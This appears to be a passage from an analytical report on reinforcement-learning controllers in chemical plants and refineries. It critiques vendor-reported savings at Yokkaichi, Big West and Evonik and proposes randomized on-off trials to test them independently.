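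How plants approve retrained models is equally unclear. ENEOS Materials replaced the Yokkaichi model in 2022, and Big West's team retrained its cracker model after the feed changed. The accounts do not specify who approved either new version, what tests it had to pass, or whether it ran in advisory mode before it regained control.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Exact limits and response times could help an attacker, and operating ranges can reveal a company's process to competitors. Publishing the approval procedure would carry much less of that risk, because a company could do it without disclosing any operating values.

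## How independent the evidence is

In each of the main deployments, the companies that built or bought the controller also supplied the figures on how well it works.

| Deployment and claim | Who measured | Who published | Baseline | Period | Data available | Outside check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi: 40% less steam | Apparently the two companies | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials | Steam previously used to hold the level, under manual control | Field test of almost a year; baseline dates not given | One percentage | None known |
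| Fadhili: 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated | Yokogawa | Not stated | Not stated | Percentages, called initial | None known |
| Big West debutanizer: 2% more throughput | Apparently the refinery and Imubit | Staff of both, in PTQ | Manual operation | Not stated | One percentage | None known |
| Kawasaki crude unit: more stable and efficient | Apparently the two companies | ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Manual operation | Not stated | Charts, no percentages | None known |
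| Chevron polyethylene reactor: half the variance in melt index | Apparently Pavilion | Pavilion | The same reactor before the controller | Not stated | Summary figures | None known |

Outside organizations looked at some of these projects, but none measured savings. Two research and consulting firms looked into whether the Japanese projects were the first of their kind, and three ministries published summaries of how the Yokkaichi and Kawasaki teams planned to assess reliability. The companies' figures may be accurate, but nobody else can check them without the underlying data.

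### The 40% steam saving

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced in 2023 that the Yokkaichi controller had cut steam consumption and CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. They define the baseline in a footnote as "the amount of steam previously used to maintain the liquid level" and the corresponding CO₂, so the 40% covers only one use of steam on one column.

The column also runs on waste heat, and the controller's job was to use as much of it as possible. For example, if the column needs 10 megawatts of heat and operators supplied 8 from waste heat and 2 from steam, a controller that draws 8.8 megawatts of waste heat needs only 1.2 megawatts of steam, which is 40% less. The 0.8 megawatts saved is 8% of the column's heat, or 0.8% of the plant's energy if the column uses a tenth of it. The companies have not published the real split between steam and waste heat or the number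 of tonnes of steam saved, so the true shares could be larger or smaller.

The CO₂ figure adds no separate evidence, because the companies tied it to the same steam.

The comparison with manual control also does not show how much of the saving required reinforcement learning. A person who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes, between other duties, tends to leave the steam valve a little too far open as a precaution. Any automatic controller that holds the level reliably could recover some of that margin. Skogestad's split-parallel scheme, for example, would add steam only once the waste-heat valve was fully open. If such a scheme had cut steam use from 100 units to 70, and the learned controller had cut it to 60, the learned controller's additional saving would be 10 units out of 70, or 14%. The plant's engineers say they tried conventional control and failed, which suggests that 70 may be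 too optimistic. But they have not described the schemes they tried, and nobody has published a test of a well-tuned alternative on this column.

The timing of the baseline could also inflate the AI's measured benefit, because most of the field test took place after a maintenance shutdown. If workers cleaned the column's heat exchangers during the shutdown, the reboiler would have absorbed more waste heat afterwards, whether operators or the AI controlled the valves. A comparison with a baseline from before the shutdown would then include the effect of the cleaning in the AI's measured benefit.

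The 40% steam figure probably understates the total energy benefit. The companies say that the controller eliminated off-specification product, which the plant previously purified again, using more energy. The footnote's wording suggests that the 40% excludes this saving.

### Ties between the sources

A ministry, a university, a customer and several trade magazines support Yokogawa's account of Yokkaichi, but nearly all of them are connected to the project.

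METI, the ministry, subsidized the Yokkaichi trial. The association that administered the subsidy also compiled METI's casebook on the subsidized projects, with Nomura Research Institute doing part of the work, so the casebook isn't an independent evaluation. One of its stated aims was to make new safety technology more appealing to plant owners. The compilers chose 10 of the 31 projects, partly to balance the topics, and interviewed the companies. The section on the Yokkaichi trial's effects lists benefits the companies expected, such as the 70 person-days of labour saved, because the AI had not yet controlled the column. The programme also subsidized an ENEOS project on automatic plant operation, apparently the one at Kawasaki, so METI seems to have helped pay for both of the projects whose owners later claimed to be first.

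Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, said in the 2023 announcement that the field test implied the model was robust. The announcement gives his title but does not mention that he helped develop the algorithm. He is well qualified to judge it, but he has a professional interest in its success.

The reliability guideline has a similar connection. Yokogawa says its manager Kobuchi and JSR's Masutani had worked together on the committee that wrote the guideline. This is not improper, since technical guidelines need people who know real plants, but the guideline's worked examples later included the two managers' companies' own Yokkaichi project.

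The plant's staff work with the controller every day, so they are closer to the evidence than anyone else. But in the interview where they put the model's reliability at 100%, they also told Yokogawa that the project had won them the President's Award, which gives them some reason to speak well of it.

Trade coverage adds less independent evidence than its volume suggests. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report on the column. Hydrocarbon Processing interviewed one of the algorithm's inventors, and Chemical Processing's podcast featured a Yokogawa consultant. Le Fil IA's later article on Fadhili repeated the savings reported in Yokogawa's own release, so it is not a second measurement.

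Sources connected to the companies can still be informative, especially when they report something against their own interest. Such admissions are more convincing than the praise around them. JSR told METI's council about the swings in the column's level, ENEOS Materials told it about the time the AI was off, and Buenemann's case study for Imubit describes the slowing gain at Big West.

### A test that could settle it

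Most published comparisons are between a period with the controller and an earlier period without it. Feed, weather, production rate and equipment condition may all have changed in between. Switching the controller on and off repeatedly on the same unit would be a fairer test.

Engineers could test a learned controller on a column by grouping the days in pairs and tossing a coin to decide whether it runs on the first or second day of each pair. They would discard data from the first few hours after every switch, while the column settles. They would choose the measure, such as tonnes of steam per tonne of product that meets its specification, before the test begins. Someone outside both companies would analyse the results.

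The length of the test depends on how much the measure varies from day to day. The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

Here n is the number of independent days in each mode, s is the standard deviation of the daily figures, and d is the size of the saving to detect, both as percentages of the average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that two equally good controllers have only a 1 in 20 chance of appearing different. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real saving of size d four times out of five. With a daily variation of 10%, the results are:

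| Real saving | Days in each mode | Length of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 392 | More than two years |
| 5% | 63 | About four months |
| 10% | 16 | About a month |
| 40% | 1 by the formula, several in practice | A week or two |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a saving as large as Yokkaichi's 40%, and even a short test would confirm or refute it. The doubt there is about the baseline. Chance could more plausibly explain Big West's 2% gain in throughput. To be confident of that gain, the refinery would have needed more than a year in each mode if the column's daily throughput varied by 10%, but only 36 days in each if it varied by 3%. PTQ doesn't report how much throughput varied or how long the comparison lasted.

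The formula assumes that days are independent, but a plant's feed and weather are usually similar from one day to the next. If half of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the following day, comparing one long run with the controller to another without it takes about three times as many days, or 189 in each mode for a 5% saving. Comparing pairs of neighbouring days, one with the controller and one without, would take only about 32 pairs, because much of what the two days share cancels out.

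The result also depends on how the analyst treats hours when operators switch the controller off. For example, suppose a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour in calm conditions and 14 during disturbances, which occur a fifth of the time, whether or not the controller is on. If operators switch the controller off during every disturbance, steam use averages 10 tonnes an hour with the controller on and 10.8 on manual days, so a controller that has no effect appears to save 7%. The analyst can avoid this by counting every hour of a day assigned to the controller, including those when operators had taken over. At Yokkaichi, where the AI was on for more than 95% of the year, the same effect would explain only about 2 percentage points of the 40%.

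Operators may also learn from the controller, as they did at Big West. Their results on manual days would then improve during the test, and comparing those days with controller days would understate how much the plant had improved from before the controller was installed.

To show what the learning contributes, the test should include a conventional controller as a third mode, preferably tuned by engineers who want it to win. If the learned controller saves one tonne of steam an hour at $30 a tonne, each day without it costs $720 and ten days cost $7,200, which should be tolerable. Persuading the operators to go back to adjusting the valves by hand on the manual days may be harder.

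A company might hope to avoid all this by working out from old records how the new controller would have performed. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and Bloor and colleagues explain why it is not yet robust enough for process plants. The basic method gives each past episode a weight:

weight = Πₜ [ π(uₜ|xₜ) / π_b(uₜ|xₜ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the new policy π would have made the recorded move, and the denominator is the probability under the old policy π_b. The product of these ratios over all the moves in an episode is that episode's weight, and the average of the weighted results estimates the new policy's performance. But most industrial controllers always make the same move in the same state. If the new controller would have made a different move at any point in an episode, the weight is zero and the episode contributes no useful information.

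Old records can't replace a live comparison, even when they come from human operators, who are less consistent. If operators made the move the new controller would have chosen 80% of the time, the chance of a match on all 96 adjustments in a day would be about one in two billion. Bloor and colleagues add that the method assumes the plant has not changed, which is doubtful because equipment fouls and wears.

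### Evonik's 6%

For comparison, engineers at Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German chemical company Evonik that makes products from four-carbon hydrocarbons, ran more than a million simulations of the plant's possible operating conditions and trained fast models on the results. A dashboard recommends settings to the operators, who decide whether to use them. The project, called COMPAS, is separate from Evonik's pilot with Imubit in Singapore.

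One application is a distillation process that separates 1-butene from similar molecules, a task much like the one at Yokkaichi. According to Chemical Processing, Evonik researchers published the method in the journal *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026. They reported that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification.

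This is fuller evidence than a press release. The researchers described their method in a scientific journal, named the process, dated the change and reported on product quality as well as steam. But they work for the company, and they compared one period with a later one. Chemical Processing says the dashboard "was associated with" the reduction, which is suitably cautious. With a daily variation of 10%, detecting a 6% saving takes about 44 independent days in each period. The dashboard has been in use since late 2024, so there could easily be enough days, and other changes at the plant are a bigger concern than chance.

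*When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), an article in Evonik's own magazine, Elements, describes the result slightly differently. It reports a fall of around 6% in specific steam consumption, meaning steam per unit of product. This matters because a plant that makes 6% less butene may use about 6% less steam a day without becoming any more efficient. The two measures agree only if production stayed roughly the same. The article also reports a cut of more than 8.8% in CO₂ emissions, but doesn't explain why emissions fell more than steam use. It says the team sees potential savings of 9% to 18% in the long term.

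Evonik's 6% and Yokkaichi's 40% have different bases, so the smaller percentage can be the larger amount. On a column that takes 15 megawatts of heat from steam, 6% is 0.9 megawatts. Yokkaichi's 40% was 0.8 megawatts in the earlier example.

Because people approve each change, the study cannot show whether closed-loop control would be safe or would save more. It does suggest that a plant can get some of the benefit from advice alone. Evonik is working on sending the model's results to the control system automatically. If this works, Evonik could compare the same model in advisory mode and in closed loop on the same process, which the accounts of Yokkaichi and Imubit's refineries do not do.

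### What academic researchers report

Academic surveys describe far more simulations than working plants. Bloor and colleagues find a "persistent gap" between successful simulations and industrial use, and suggest that many algorithms' need for large amounts of data may explain it. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), another survey, cites six process-control studies validated on physical systems. It attributes the shortage of real applications to the extra engineering and software work, the complexity of the algorithms, and unresolved problems with data needs and closed-loop stability.

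Two of the real cases that Bloor and colleagues describe differ from Yokkaichi in how the controller learned. The first controller regulated the acidity of an open photobioreactor, in which algae grow in sunlight. The researchers first trained it to imitate a PID controller, then adjusted it daily on the real reactor. It tracked its target better and with less control effort. The second set temperatures in an industrial dividing wall column, a distillation column whose internal wall lets it separate several products at once. Its developers trained it on records of manual operation, then fine-tuned it online. Both cases are useful evidence that reinforcement learning can work outside a simulator, but the researchers were evaluating their own controllers.

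The surveys mainly cover scientific papers, so they can easily miss a commercial controller that a company has announced only in a press release. The gap they describe is partly due to companies not publishing papers about the controllers they use.

University researchers have more freedom to publish a disappointing result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controller on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two engines that produce heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes, the controller chose one of three settings for each of them. A conventional rule-based controller would take over if the temperature left its permitted range.

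The learned controller beat the rule-based one in simulation, but in a three-day test on the real equipment it kept the network stable without outperforming the rule-based controller. Although the engineers had calibrated their simulator with real measurements, its totals over a two-day check were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Some calibrated values also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. These errors are as large as many of the savings companies report. They may partly cancel when both controllers run on the same simulator, but a learned controller can also exploit them.

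Lademann and colleagues studied a heating network rather than a chemical plant, and three days are too few to measure a small difference. But they report the baseline, the simulator's error and the unfavourable outcome, while vendors have published less detail about most of their successes.

### Failures that nobody announces

Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a trial, because the vendor doesn't want to advertise it and the plant has little reason to explain it. This can make the published record look good even if the controllers achieve nothing. Suppose 20 plants try controllers that have no effect, and random variation gives their measured savings a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around zero. About half of the plants will appear to save something. If only those plants publish, the average published saving will be about 4%.

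Such selection cannot plausibly explain a figure as large as 40%, but it could account for some of the gains of a few percent. It also makes it hard to interpret the lack of further news from Fadhili and from Preem's Lysekil refinery, which is as consistent with an unpublicized success as with a stalled project.

The companies' accounts of Yokkaichi, Kawasaki, Fadhili and Imubit's refineries mention no fire, injury or toxic release that a learned controller caused. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because the companies chose what to include. Official accident records would be more independent evidence, if investigators noted which software was controlling the plant. But they would still omit most of the harm a poor controller is likely to do, such as wasting steam and making off-specification product.

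Even a complete and honest record would be too short to rule out rare accidents. ENEOS Materials says the Yokkaichi controller has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. If such problems occurred at random, once every 16 months on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. Showing with 95% confidence that they occur less than once every 100 years on average would take 300 years of trouble-free operation, combined across similar controllers. Imubit's more than 100 closed-loop applications could accumulate that in three years. However, the company's published claims cover applications and profits, not incidents, and combining the applications would make sense only if they carried similar risks.

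### The case for trusting the companies

Even so, named customers have kept using the controllers, which gives some reason to trust the reported results. ENEOS Materials has relied on its controller for years, and Big West installed two more after its first. According to Imubit, refiners have also presented their closed-loop work at a meeting of AFPM, the American refining and petrochemical trade association. Engineers who exaggerate in front of other refiners risk their reputations.

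Continued use is good evidence that a customer finds a controller worth having, but much weaker evidence for a particular performance figure. ENEOS Materials would probably keep a controller that saved 10% of the steam and spared its operators an interruption every 15 minutes, so its continued use doesn't confirm the 40% figure.

Companies also have good reasons to keep plant data secret. A competitor who knew a column's steam use and production could estimate its costs. But companies could publish a daily index of steam per tonne of product, scaled so that its average before the controller was introduced is 100. This would reveal neither steam use nor production. They could also let an auditor examine the raw data in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

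Refineries also bought conventional APC without waiting for independent trials, and Qin and Badgwell's survey of the field relied on vendors' counts, so it would be unfair to hold learned controllers to a higher standard of proof. But by 1999 the vendors in that survey had reported more than 4,600 applications, and an engineer who doubted a vendor's claims could ask colleagues at other plants. Imubit's customers are starting to have that option. Someone considering FKDPP has only two named plants to ask about, and only one of them has announced formal adoption.

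Unlike an outside reader, a buyer can test the controller on its own plant. The buyer can write an on-off test into the contract and make part of the payment depend on the result.
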